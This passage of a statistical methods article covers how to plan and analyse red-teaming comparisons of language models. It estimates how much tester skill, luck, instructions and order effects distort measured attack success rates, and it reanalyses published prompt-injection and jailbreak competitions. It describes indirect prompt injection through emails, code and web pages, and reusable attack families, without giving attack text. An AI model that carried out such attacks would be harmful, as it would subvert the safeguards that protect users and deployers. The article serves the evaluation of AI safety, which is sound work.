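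An analyst will rarely be able to detect such a bias in the data. One check is to add each tester's two success rates and compare the totals of testers who attacked the models in opposite orders. But this compares different people, so it includes all the variation in skill that the crossed design was meant to remove. In the halving example, with 28 testers making 50 attempts on each model, the difference in totals has a standard error of about 9.5 points. The carry-over in the example above would change that difference by three points. A nonsignificant result is therefore weak evidence that testers learned nothing useful.

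More elaborate sequences can remove some forms of carry-over. *Multivariate Analysis of Data From Crossover Clinical Trials* calls a design strongly balanced if each treatment follows every treatment, including itself, equally often. For example, half of the testers could attack the models in the order A, B, B and the other half in the order B, A, A. A lesson learned from attacking A is then as likely to affect another session with A as it is to affect a session with B. This works if the lesson lasts for one session and helps equally against either model. Those assumptions are more realistic for drug effects, which fade, than for jailbreaks.

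A better option may be the counterbalanced design described by Judd and colleagues, in which no tester pursues the same goal twice. The evaluator divides the testers into two groups and the goals into two lists. The first group attacks A with the first list and B with the second, and the other group does the reverse. Every tester still attacks both models, and every goal is still tried on both, so neither generally strong testers nor generally easy goals favour one model. Testers cannot reuse an answer or a prompt written for a particular goal, but they can still reuse general techniques. The comparison also loses some precision, because a tester who is especially good at certain goals now tries each of them on only one model.

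Evaluators can also show testers both models' responses at the same time, so that neither model has the advantage of coming first. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI asked 25 specialists in defence, intelligence and law enforcement to try to get help with planning violent attacks. They saw responses from gpt-5-thinking and the older o3 in parallel, without the models' names, which prevented them from favouring a model because of its reputation. The testers judged gpt-5-thinking safer in 65.1% of comparisons, with a 95% interval from 63.7% to 66.5%. But a tester who adapts the next message to a promising answer from one model may send the other a message that suits it poorly. The result also doesn't give a failure rate for either model, because it measures which answers seemed safer.

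That interval is as narrow as one from about 4,450 independent judgments. It would be too narrow to apply to specialists in general if the share of comparisons in which each tester preferred gpt-5-thinking varied across the 25 testers with a standard deviation above about 3.5 points. Even then, 65% is far enough from 50% that specialists in general could easily still prefer gpt-5-thinking.

Automated attackers largely avoid the problem, because an evaluator can restart them from scratch. With human testers, the evaluator must weigh a possible bias against the variation that separate groups would add. In the halving example, 28 testers in a crossed design give a standard error of 1.8 points, and the 1.5-point bias from unequal carry-over raises the typical error to about 2.3 points. Splitting the testers into separate groups, with the same total number of trials, removes the bias but raises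 the standard error to 5.0 points. Separate groups would be more accurate only if the bias exceeded about 4.7 points, which is nearly the entire true gap.

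## Estimating the skill and luck shares from trial data

An evaluator can estimate the skill share (ρ) and the tester-by-model interaction from a pilot study or old red-teaming records, if the records include the tester, model, goal, order and result of each attempt.

### Subtracting the spread that chance would produce

Suppose 20 testers each make 50 attempts against one model. They succeed on 10% of attempts on average, and their observed success rates have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. If all 20 had the same 10% chance of success, luck alone would give their observed rates a variance of 0.10 × 0.90 / 50 = 0.0018, a standard deviation of 4.2 points. The observed variance is 0.08² = 0.0064, which is 3.6 times as large. That ratio estimates the design effect, 1 + 49ρ, so ρ is about 0.05. The testers' true success probabilities then have a standard deviation of just under 7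 points.

Statisticians usually set out the same calculation as an analysis of variance. *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient* gives the formula, which for *m* trials per tester is

ρ̂ = (BMS − WMS) / (BMS + (m − 1)WMS)

BMS, the between-tester mean square, is *m* times the variance of the testers' observed rates and equals 0.32 here. WMS, the within-tester mean square, is the average variance of outcomes within one tester's record and equals about 0.086. The estimate of ρ is again 0.05. This method does not assume how skill is distributed, but it does assume that each tester's chance of success stays fixed and that one attempt does not affect the next. It also tends to underestimate ρ.

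The subtraction matters most when testers make few attempts. If equally able testers each make five attempts with a 10% chance of success, their observed success rates will have a standard deviation of 13 percentage points by chance alone. Without the subtraction, an analyst would mistake this variation for large differences in skill, and recruiting more testers would not remove the error. Wang measured the effect on maths problems, using five answers per problem to estimate how much the true gap between two models varied across problems. Without the correction, the typical error was about 70%, even with 2,000 problems.

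Evaluators can estimate the tester-by-model interaction in the same way. Suppose the 20 testers also make 50 attempts each on model B and succeed on 5%. Suppose also that the differences between each tester's two rates have a standard deviation of 7 points. The variance of these differences is 0.0049, and luck accounts for about 0.0026 of it. The remaining 0.0023 is the estimated variance of the testers' true differences, which gives a standard deviation of about 4.8 points.

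### How uncertain the estimate is

Another 20 testers would have produced a different spread. If observed rates follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for their variance runs from 0.58 to 2.13 times the observed value. The design effect could therefore be from about 2 to 8, and ρ from 0.02 to 0.13. The next table shows how this range changes with pilot size when the observed spread is the same. The last column gives the number of testers per model needed to compare failure rates of 10% and 5%, with a separate group of testers for each model and 50 trials per tester.

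| Testers in the pilot | 95% range for ρ | Design effect | Testers needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.006 to 0.58 | 1.3 to 29 | 12 to 254 |
| 10 | 0.01 to 0.22 | 1.7 to 12 | 15 to 103 |
| 20 | 0.02 to 0.13 | 2.1 to 7.6 | 18 to 66 |
| 100 | 0.04 to 0.08 | 2.7 to 4.8 | 24 to 42 |

Even these ranges are probably too narrow. When failures are rare, testers' success rates tend to be skewed, with many weak testers and a few strong ones, so the estimated variance depends heavily on whether the pilot happened to include a strong one.

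For *k* testers, the standard error of the estimate is roughly

SE(ρ̂) = (1 − ρ)[1 + (m − 1)ρ] √( 2 / [m(m − 1)(k − 1)] )

If ρ is 0.05, a pilot of 1,000 attempts estimates it with a standard error of about 0.02, whether 20 testers make 50 attempts each or 100 testers make 10 each. If ρ is 0.3, using 100 testers instead of 20 reduces the standard error from 0.07 to 0.04. An evaluator who suspects large differences in skill should therefore use more testers, with fewer attempts each.

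Adam, Twabi and Manda (2021) found in *A simulation study for evaluating the performance of clustering measures* that estimates of the intraclass correlation were generally unbiased with at least ten clusters of at least 20 observations. They recommend 300 clusters of 50 to make the bias negligible. But unbiased estimates are only right on average over many studies, so the estimate from a single pilot with ten testers can still be far off, as the table shows.

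Small pilots often produce an estimate of ρ that is zero or negative. If the true ρ is 0.05 and five testers make ten attempts each, this happens roughly 40% of the time. Analysts commonly replace negative estimates with zero, as *Intracluster correlation coefficients for neonatal trials* does, because a share of variance cannot be negative. A planner should not treat such a zero as evidence that testers are equally able, and should look at the upper end of the interval instead. Negative values should be kept when averaging several pilots, because replacing them with zero raises the average.

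### Split halves and the Spearman–Brown formula

Skill should show up as repeated success. To test for this, an evaluator can divide each tester's attempts at random into two halves and correlate the two success rates across testers. In the example, halves of 25 attempts would have a correlation of about 0.58. Psychologists call this split-half reliability. It understates how reliable the full record is, because each half contains only half the attempts. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910, corrects for this. If a record with reliability *r* becomes *n* times as long, its reliability becomes

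R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Doubling the length gives 0.73, so skill accounts for about 73% of the variance in the testers' 50-attempt rates and luck for 27%. Setting *n* to 1/25 gives the reliability of a single attempt, ρ, which is again 0.05.

The formula also extends from a single attempt to an average of several. Skill and luck contribute equally to a tester's average after (1 − ρ)/ρ attempts, which is about 18 in the example, 99 if ρ is 0.01 and 3 if ρ is 0.25.

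Splitting the records by time instead of at random can reveal whether a tester's advantage lasts. Martin, Girling and colleagues (2016), in *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials*, studied diabetes patients at 430 British general practices. Blood-sugar measurements from the same practice had a correlation of 0.035 within the same year but 0.019 between different years. A tester's attempts may likewise be more alike within a session than across sessions. If so, a one-afternoon pilot would overstate ρ for a study that spreads each tester's attempts over several weeks.

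### The beta-binomial model and shrinkage

The beta-binomial model assumes that testers' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/(α + β), and ρ is 1/(α + β + 1). Software finds the α and β that make the testers' successes most likely. If the mean is 10% and ρ is 0.052, α is about 1.8 and β is about 16.4. Unlike the simple subtraction, the model is easy to use when testers made different numbers of attempts.

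It also gives a better estimate of each tester's skill than the raw success rate does. For a tester with *S* successes in *m* attempts, the estimate is

(α + S) / (α + β + m)

This is the rate the tester would have after about 18 additional attempts at the group's average of 10%. A tester who succeeded on 15 of 50 attempts gets an estimate of 25% instead of 30%, and one who never succeeded gets 2.7% instead of zero. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. The best observed rate in a group usually belongs to someone who was lucky as well as skilled, so an evaluator who invites the top testers back should expect them to do worse the second time. However, analysts should not calculate ρ from the adjusted rates, because their standard deviation (5.9 points in the example) is less than the true spread.

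The beta-binomial model assumes that success rates across testers follow a beta distribution, and this assumption can affect the results. In the earlier population, where one tester in ten succeeds on 10% of attempts and the others never do, ten testers making 30 attempts each have a 37% chance of recording no failures. Under a beta distribution with the same mean and ρ, that chance is 24%. The model is therefore safer for estimating ρ than for interpreting a trial with no failures, unless the evaluator has checked that it fits.

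Wang found that one member of this family fitted language models' scores on individual benchmark questions well. Its parameters are α = *p* and β = 1 − *p*, where *p* is the model's average accuracy. Because α + β = 1, ρ is one half, so differences between questions account for half the variance of single answers.

### Logistic mixed models

The methods so far treat testers as the only lasting source of variation. Goals also differ in difficulty, and a logistic mixed model can estimate several sources together. It works with the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value, and adds up the contributions:

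log-odds = model + tester + goal + tester × model + goal × model

Each of the two models has a fixed effect, which is a single number. The other terms are random effects. The analyst treats them as draws from normal distributions with a mean of zero, and the software estimates the variances. The tester × model variance measures the size of the tester-by-model interaction on the log-odds scale, and the goal × model variance measures the size of the goal-by-model interaction. Testers don't all have to attempt every goal, as long as the sets of goals they attempt overlap enough.

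Keller and colleagues applied mixed models to 22 language models on three benchmarks. Their estimates of accuracy on the wider population of questions were close to simple averages and had narrower confidence intervals, but required extra assumptions. NIST describes two tasks, word problems about small tables and judgments of logical validity, on which the tested models averaged roughly 83%. More of the variation on the table problems lay between questions, and the models were more consistent when they repeated a question, while more of the variation on the logic problems lay between repeated answers to the same question. Two groups of testers with the same average success rate could differ in the same way and would then need different sample sizes.

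The UK's AI Security Institute has built a Bayesian version, HiBayES, for evaluations with several levels of grouping. In a small pilot, a prior for each variance can keep the estimate from being zero, but with only five testers the estimate will depend heavily on the prior.

### Log-odds and probabilities

Mixed-model software often reports an intraclass correlation that is wrong for the design effect. If σ² is the variance of tester effects in log-odds, the usual formula, which *Analysing cluster randomised controlled trials using GLMM, GEE1, GEE2, and QIF* gives for yes-or-no outcomes, is

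ρ(log-odds) = σ² / (σ² + π²/3)

This formula is based on a model in which each attempt has a hidden continuous score and succeeds if that score passes a threshold. Luck contributes a variance of π²/3, about 3.29, to the score. The design effect, however, requires the correlation between the observed successes and failures, so Martin, Girling and colleagues warn against using the log-odds figure to calculate it.

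A σ² of 0.55 with an average success rate of 10% corresponds to the ρ of about 0.05 in the example, but the correlation on the log-odds scale is 0.14. With 50 trials per tester, mistakenly entering 0.14 in the design effect gives 8.0 instead of 3.5, and the evaluator would recruit 70 testers per model when 31 were enough.

The gap between the two scales also widens as failures become rarer. If σ² is 0.55, the log-odds correlation is 0.14 whatever the failure rate. But ρ is 0.11 when attacks succeed half the time, 0.05 when they succeed 10% of the time and 0.007 when they succeed 1% of the time. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* therefore recommends a separate estimate for each arm of a trial, which in red teaming means one for each model.

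To convert σ² into ρ, an analyst can simulate many tester effects, turn each into a success probability, and divide the variance of these probabilities by p(1 − p). *The coefficient of determination R2 and intra-class correlation coefficient* describes an approximation that replaces π²/3 with 1/[p(1 − p)]. In the example, this approximation gives 0.55 / (0.55 + 11.1) = 0.047.

The size of the tester-by-model interaction also depends on the scale. If B halves every tester's success rate and the rates are low, the log-odds fall by nearly the same amount for everyone, so a mixed model on the log-odds scale would show almost no interaction. But a tester who succeeds on 20% of attempts loses ten percentage points, while one who succeeds on 2% loses one, and the sample-size formula for a crossed design depends on those differences in points.

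### Using a pilot to choose a design

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced in 1963, uses these estimates to choose a trial design. A first study, the G study, estimates how much variance each source contributes. A second, the D study, uses those estimates to calculate how precise other designs would be, without new trials.

Suppose that a pilot finds a variance of 0.0023 for the tester-by-model interaction, 0.01 for the goal-by-model interaction and 0.13 for the luck in one trial on each model. If *k* testers share *g* goals and make *N* trials per model in all, the variance of the gap is about

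0.0023/k + 0.01/g + 0.13/N

With 20 testers who attempt each of 25 goals twice on each model, *N* is 1,000 and the standard error is 2.5 points. Doubling the number of trials reduces the standard error to 2.4 points, as does doubling the number of testers while keeping the total number of trials the same. Having the same 20 testers attempt 50 goals once each reduces it to 2.1 points without adding trials.

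Messing tested this way of planning on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. A small pilot showed that about 80% of the variance came from questions, so the plan was to add new questions first and vary the wording of the instructions once the questions ran out. Asking each question three times, with the same total number of model calls, produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those under the plan.

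The calculation depends on which sources of variation the analyst treats as samples from a wider population. Messing treats questions and wordings as samples but the judge model as a deliberate choice. In a comparison of A and B, the models are also deliberate choices, while testers and goals are samples if the claim extends beyond those in the study.

A G study can only separate sources of variation that vary independently in its data. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) analysed 14,400 essay scores, one for each combination of writer, task and two parts of the scoring software. Because no combination was repeated, the analysis could not separate the interaction of all four from random error. Likewise, if each tester attempts each goal once per model, an evaluator cannot tell whether a tester who succeeds is good at that goal against that model or was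 just lucky. Having testers repeat some of these attempts in the pilot would separate this skill from luck.

### Scoring testers and models together

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions from the same answers. In the version that Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, the probability that model *m* responds safely to prompt *j* is

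P = 1 / (1 + exp[−aⱼ(θₘ − bⱼ)])

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the prompt's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply the prompt separates weaker models from stronger ones.

Rating systems for games can account for the attacker's skill. LMSYS's *RedTeam Arena* (2024) is an online game in which thousands of players have tried to make models say forbidden words. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) explain in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that the game rates players, models and target phrases jointly, using a relative of the Elo ratings used in chess. The simplest version of such a rating system calculates the log-odds of a successful attack by adding the player's skill to the target's easiness and subtracting the model's resistance. A model that happens to face strong players then does not get a worse rating for it, provided that some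 of those players also attack other models.

The game updates its ratings after every attempt. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that such ratings adapt when conditions change but never settle on a final value, whereas ratings fitted to all the data at once do settle if a true value exists. Fitting all the data at once is better for comparing two fixed models.

A single rating for each player and model leaves out the tester-by-model interaction, such as when a player knows a trick that works only on A. Confidence intervals computed without this interaction will be too narrow for a claim about players in general. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a similar limitation among models, where one underlying ability explained 47% of the variation in scores across the eight benchmarks and three explained 77%.

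These statistical models also have many parameters, so their estimates can be unstable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their 192 language models into random halves, used one half to pick a benchmark's 25 most discriminating prompts, and used the other to re-estimate those prompts' discrimination. On AdvBench, the prompts kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. Adding priors that pull extreme values towards typical ones, another form of shrinkage, raised this to 68%. Wang, however, argues that when language models' answers vary a lot between attempts, a few questions cannot give a reliable signal under any statistical model of this kind.

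Item response models can make nearly equal raw scores look far apart. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on one benchmark, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of this spread comes from the log-odds scale. Safety scores of 0.957 and 0.999 look similar, but they correspond to failure rates of 4.3% and 0.1%. The log-odds scale makes such a difference easier to see, but it doesn't reduce the number of trials needed to establish it.

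### Records that give misleading estimates

Very rare successes leave almost no data for estimating the skill share. If 20 testers make 50 attempts each and only four attempts succeed, there is a 27% chance that at least two of the four belong to the same tester even if everyone is equally able. A repeat success is therefore weak evidence of skill. The evaluator can instead estimate σ² from a pilot on easier goals and convert it to ρ at the hard goals' lower success rate. This assumes that testers' log-odds of success vary as much on hard goals as on easy ones, which the pilot cannot confirm.

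Success rates can also mislead when testers stop after a success. If every tester has a 10% chance per attempt and stops at the first success, their individual success rates average 26%, because someone who succeeds immediately scores 100%. The rates also have a standard deviation of 28 points, even though the testers are all equally skilled. Subtracting chance variation in the usual way doesn't correct this, and neither does splitting the records in half. The beta-binomial and logistic mixed models can still work if analysts fit them by maximum likelihood and testers decided when to stop based only on the recorded outcomes. The second condition fails if a tester quits after sensing that an attack is hopeless.

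Learning is harder to correct for. Suppose that equally able testers have a 1% chance on each attempt of finding a trick that works immediately and on every later attempt. The failure rate is about 5% over ten attempts per tester and 22% over 50. The estimated ρ over 50 attempts is about 0.6, because some testers find the trick early and others never do. An evaluator who used a ten-attempt pilot to plan a 50-attempt study would expect less than a quarter of the failure rate the study would find. Adding the attempt number to a mixed model captures steady improvement shared by all testers, but not sudden discoveries. The pilot should therefore give each tester as many attempts as the main study will.

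Letting testers choose their own goals can hide differences in their skill. For example, strong testers might succeed on 20% of attempts at easy goals and 5% at hard ones, while weak testers succeed on 5% and 1%. If the strong testers pick hard goals and the weak ones pick easy goals, everyone succeeds 5% of the time and the estimated ρ is zero. A mixed model with goal effects cannot fix this if the two groups never attempt the same goals, because it cannot separate goal difficulty from tester skill. Assigning goals at random, even for only part of each tester's attempts, provides the overlap needed to separate them.

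## What red-teaming records show about differences between testers

Several large red-teaming projects have published their numbers of participants, attacks and successful attacks. None of the organisers set out to estimate the skill share, ρ, but their figures give some idea of how much testers differ.

Such figures can reflect effort rather than skill. If a group of testers makes a share *a* of all attempts and has a share *s* of all successes, its success rate is s/a times the overall rate. Suppose ten testers in a hundred have 80% of the successes. If they also make 80% of the attempts, they are on average no more successful per attempt than the other testers. If they make only 10% of the attempts, their success rate is eight times the average, which is evidence of skill.

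### Most attempts come from a few people

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attacks by 324 US crowdworkers on 12 early Anthropic models, which came in three sizes and four types. The researchers assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which model they were attacking. Each attack was a conversation, usually of one to four turns, on a topic of the worker's choice. The worker then rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

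About 50 of the 324 workers (15%) made 80% of the attacks. If workloads were equal within this busy group and within the rest, differences in skill add 4.3 times as much variance to the pooled success rate as they would if all 324 had made the same number of attacks. For a claim about crowdworkers in general, the sample is then equivalent to about 75 workers with equal workloads. The real number is lower because workloads also varied within each group.

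Making many attacks is weak evidence of a tester's skill. Anthropic recruited 307 of the workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and paid them for each set of five conversations, which rewarded speed. Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers reused a single template to produce many attacks with little thought.

The researchers also estimated that some workers were particularly effective while others were not. To check whether these differences had distorted the comparison of models, they fitted a linear mixed model with a random intercept for each worker's general ability. They also adjusted for the recruitment platform and for how harmful the worker's stated plan was. The main results held, as models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback still became harder to attack as they grew, and the other three types still showed no clear trend with size.

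This is reassuring given how uneven the workloads were. However, a random intercept shifts a worker's results by the same amount on every model, so it does not capture the tester-by-model interaction. A few prolific workers whose tricks suited one type of model could still have affected the ranking. The paper also does not report the adjusted estimates, so readers cannot see how much they changed.

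Self-ratings also complicate comparisons between testers, because a worker who rates their own attacks generously will look skilled. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations, their agreement with each other and with the attacker on whether the attack had succeeded was only 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The estimates of effectiveness use an automated harmlessness score instead of self-ratings, but that score also has errors.

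### Whether the busiest testers are also the best

In a 2026 competition, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts to attack 13 models by hiding commands in emails, code and web pages that the models had to process (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). They succeeded 8,648 times, or on 3.2% of attempts.

The top 50 participants, 11% of the total, made about 88% of the attempts and had about 88% of the successes. If the same 50 people led in both, s/a is about 1, and they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else. The paper may have ranked participants separately by attempts and by successes, so the two groups could differ. Even then, no 50 people had more than about 88% of the successes, so the busiest 50 cannot have had a success rate much above the 3.2% average.

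Dziemian and colleagues interpret the uneven contributions as a sign that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. A few participants clearly did, but based on these figures, their influence came from effort. The figures do not show that the 50 were equally able, because the group's average would be the same if half of them had succeeded on 6% of attempts and the other half on almost none.

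The attacks are better evidence of skill. The researchers searched a sample of 2,679 successful attacks for families of attacks that worked in at least three scenarios with only minor changes. They found five families, and in four of them a single person had written every attack, while nine people contributed to the fifth. The most versatile family worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. When planning a comparison, having such an attack counts as skill, regardless of how the tester found it.

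The four single-author families contain 98 attacks, less than 4% of the sample. Their share of all successes may be larger, because the sample included at most nine attacks for each combination of model and scenario. Dziemian and colleagues also saw successes against two models rise sharply when participants discovered widely effective attacks.

Luck also affected individual successes, since some successful attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same models. At least half worked again against the Claude and GPT models, although only about 1% of first attempts against the Claude models had succeeded, so attacks differed greatly in quality. Only part of that variation comes from lasting differences between testers, because one person can write both good and bad attacks, and some scenarios are easier than others.

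For an earlier competition, held in March and April 2025, the published figures on individuals cover only successes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a total of about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 participants against 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 of the attempts succeeded. Gray Swan (2025), which ran the event, ranks people on its leaderboard by "unique breaks", apparently counting each combination of model and scenario once. The top five tied at 924, and the tenth had 835.

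The ten leaders made up about 0.5% of participants and had at least 14% of the successes. Gray Swan does not say how many attempts they made. At the competition's overall success rate of 3.5%, a participant would need nearly 27,000 attempts to get 924 successes, or about 900 a day for a month. The leaders therefore probably had higher success rates than average, although a dedicated participant might have come close to that pace.

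The leaderboard is also poor at separating the best testers. The top five each broke 95% of the 968 combinations of model and scenario, and their exact tie suggests that they had run out of combinations to break. Gray Swan ranked them by speed. A second success on the same combination would not have raised anyone's count, so participants had a reason to stop once they had succeeded. This would distort their individual success rates, as it does when testers quit after a success in a pilot.

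Differences between tasks could also look like differences in skill. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives average success rates of 5.7% for attacks typed directly into a chat and 27.1% for attacks hidden in material that the agent read. (These averages are calculated on a different basis from the overall 3.5%.) A participant who concentrated on hidden attacks would have looked far more skilled than an equally able one who used the chat. The timing of attacks mattered as well. According to the paper, OpenAI's o3 may have an inflated failure rate because it was added late, presumably after participants had practised on other models.

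### Harder tasks reveal larger differences

In September 2025, the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box held a ten-day contest with 11 tasks, such as getting a chatbot to reveal protected data. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses the 217 players who completed at least one task. About 98% of them completed the easiest task and 34% the hardest. The 98% is high partly because the analysis leaves out the 287 people who registered but completed nothing.

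The same players tended to succeed repeatedly. Seventy-two players completed all 11 tasks. Given the completion rates, about six would have done so if success on one task had been unrelated to success on the others.

Bozdemir and colleagues also show that 73 of the 124 teams with ten or more completed tasks succeeded at the final task, compared with one of the other 93. This contrast is slightly circular because the final task counts towards the ten. The published counts allow a comparison that avoids this. Of the 123 teams that completed all ten of the other tasks, 72 (59%) also completed the final one, compared with two of the remaining 94.

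Whether a team had completed the other ten tasks explains 35% of the variance in which teams completed the last one. Among the 170 teams that tried the last task, it explains 24%. Lasting differences between teams must account for at least as much variance as any such predictor, so ρ for this task was probably at least 0.24.

That estimate treats all of a team's attempts at the task as one trial, so persistence and free time count as skill, and ρ for single attempts could be much lower. The paper reports how many times each task was launched and completed, but not how many messages players sent, so its data can't give a success rate per attempt.

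The easiest task would have shown almost no difference in skill between players, because only four of the 217 failed to complete it. An evaluator who tests only easy goals could conclude that testers are interchangeable and then find large differences between them on hard goals.

### How much skill would undermine one comparison

Dziemian and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1.0%. Between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models. These numbers are enough to calculate how much tester skill could influence the outcomes before such a comparison became unreliable.

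Suppose that 145 people attacked each model, that nobody attacked both, and that everyone made the same number of attempts. Suppose also that Sonnet received 12,000 attempts, as Opus did. Each person then made about 83. Detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5% with 80% power takes 4,670 independent trials per model, so the design effect can be at most 12,000 / 4,670 = 2.57. Setting 1 + 82ρ equal to 2.57 gives a maximum ρ of 0.019. The maximum is 0.017 with 130 people per model and 0.021 with 160.

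| Skill share, ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size per model | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12,000 | 99% |
| 0.01 | 1.8 | 6,600 | 91% |
| 0.02 | 2.6 | 4,550 | 79% |
| 0.05 | 5.1 | 2,360 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 1,310 | 32% |

When failures are this rare, a skill share of 0.02 would arise if one tester in ten succeeded on about 5% of attempts against Sonnet and the rest succeeded on about 0.5%. An open competition that attracts both professionals and beginners could easily have that much spread.

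The observed gap could still be real even if the comparison had low power. Under the same assumptions, a measured gap of half a point would remain statistically significant up to a skill share of about 0.05.

The tolerable skill share of 0.019 assumes that everyone made the same number of attempts and that a separate group attacked each model. The first assumption makes the figure too high, and the second makes it too low. If 50 of the 145 people made 88% of the attempts on each model, pooling all attempts would lower the tolerable share to about 0.008. Some people certainly attacked several models, since with 13 models and about 145 attackers each, the average participant attacked about four. If the same 145 people had attacked both Claude models equally often, and each had succeeded half as often against Opus, the tolerable share would be about 0.12. The true limit depends on how much the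 two groups overlapped, which the paper does not report.

Dziemian and colleagues offer a different reason to trust the ranking. They found no clear relationship between a model's failure rate and the number of people who attacked it, and suggest that the differences in failure rates therefore reflect the models. But two groups of 145 people can still differ in ability and in how they divide the work.

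The rerun of the 2,679 successful attacks is stronger evidence, because every model that could process images was tested on the same attacks. Opus 4.5 had the lowest failure rate, at 2.5%. Differences between groups of attackers cannot directly explain that result, but the collection favored Opus over Sonnet. It contained 150 attacks that had originally succeeded against Sonnet and only 44 that had succeeded against Opus, and an attack is especially likely to work again on the same model.

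Larger gaps are much less likely to be due to differences between testers. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 8.5% of attempts. With 145 equally busy testers per model, the gap between it and Opus would be about six standard errors even if ρ were 0.3. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that sharp differences between models make such competitions useful to people choosing one. That is reasonable for a seventeenfold difference in failure rates, but a twofold difference needs an analysis that accounts for who made the attempts.

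The published confidence intervals do not appear to account for differences between testers. For scenarios in which agents use software tools, the paper gives a success rate of 4.82% with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%, which is about the width that 90,000 independent attempts would produce. If 464 people each made an equal share of those attempts, and the correlation between attempts by the same person (ρ) were 0.02, the interval should be more than twice as wide for a claim about participants in general.

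### Instructions can also change the result

Two groups of equally able testers may get different results because their organisers gave them different instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words. Some specified one harm, while others covered anything harmful.

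To measure the effect of instructions, one study took those from five real exercises, including the one that Ganguli and colleagues ran, and rewrote them for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets. One attacking model followed each set and wrote 100 attacks against each of five target models, 22,500 in all. The attack method and the judge also stayed the same throughout.

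Feffer and colleagues then used a logistic mixed model to estimate how much each choice changed the log-odds of success.

| Source of variation | Variance in log-odds | Typical change in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | 0.074 | 1.31 times |
| Kind of harm named in the instructions | 0.046 | 1.24 times |
| Exercise that the instructions came from | 0.021 | 1.16 times |

The conclusion that instructions mattered nearly as much as the target model depends on treating the kind of harm as part of the instructions. An evaluator comparing two models would normally treat the kind of harm as part of the goal and keep it the same for both. The variance for the source exercise is less than a third of that for the target model, but this understates the exercise's effect because the mixed model accounts separately for two features of the source text, examples and definitions of harm.

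These variances are also very uncertain, because they come from only five targets, three kinds of harm and five source exercises. Even if the researchers had measured each target's effect perfectly, a 95% interval for the variance between targets would run from about 0.03 to 0.6. The interval for the variance between kinds of harm would run from about 0.01 to 1.8. The data are therefore consistent with instructions mattering much less or much more than the target.

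Some individual features of the instructions had sizeable effects on attack success. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. The success rate was 15.1% when the instructions defined harm and 18.7% when they did not. Attacks succeeded more often with short or long instructions than with medium-length ones. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of examples and definitions may reflect other differences between the five source texts.

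The reported significance levels also call for caution because the mixed model has no term for the individual set of instructions. After adjusting for the harm, the source and the target, it treats the hundreds of attacks written from one set as independent, even though each length category contains only about 15 sets. This is the same mistake as counting every attempt by a tester separately, and it makes the *p*-values too small. The broad pattern is more convincing than any single *p*-value, since the main findings recurred when the researchers used a frontier model as the attacker.

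If the company gave model A's testers instructions with examples and model B's testers instructions without them, an effect as large as the one in this experiment would create a seven-point gap between two equally safe models. The experiment used only language models as attackers, so we don't know whether human testers respond to instructions in the same way.

### No published skill share for testers

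None of these projects publishes a skill share for single attempts, which is the figure that a planner needs.

| Project | Testers | Attempts | Published information about individual testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | 324 | 38,961 | Workloads, a plot of effectiveness, and data with worker identifiers |
| 2025 agent competition | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | Successes of the top ten |
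| 2026 prompt-injection competition | 464 | 271,588 | Cumulative shares of attempts and successes |
| 2025 HackerOne contest | 217 | Not counted | Number of tasks completed |
| Feffer and colleagues | One attacking model, then a second | 22,500 in the main experiment | None |

In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, Van Doren and Ford (2025) had 26 red teamers write 726 prompts and sent every prompt to four models. With an average of 28 prompts per person, this crossed design could have been used to estimate both the share of variation due to tester skill and the tester-by-model interaction. But their mixed-effects model has random intercepts for the prompts and for the 17 people who rated the responses, and none for the red teamers.

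*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports an intraclass correlation of 0.693 for attacks grouped by the harmful behaviour they target. This figure is on the log-odds scale, so it cannot go into the design effect. The underlying standard deviation of 2.73 corresponds to an intraclass correlation of at most about 0.5 on the scale of successes and failures. The result suggests that the choice of target behaviours can matter a great deal, but it gives no information about testers.

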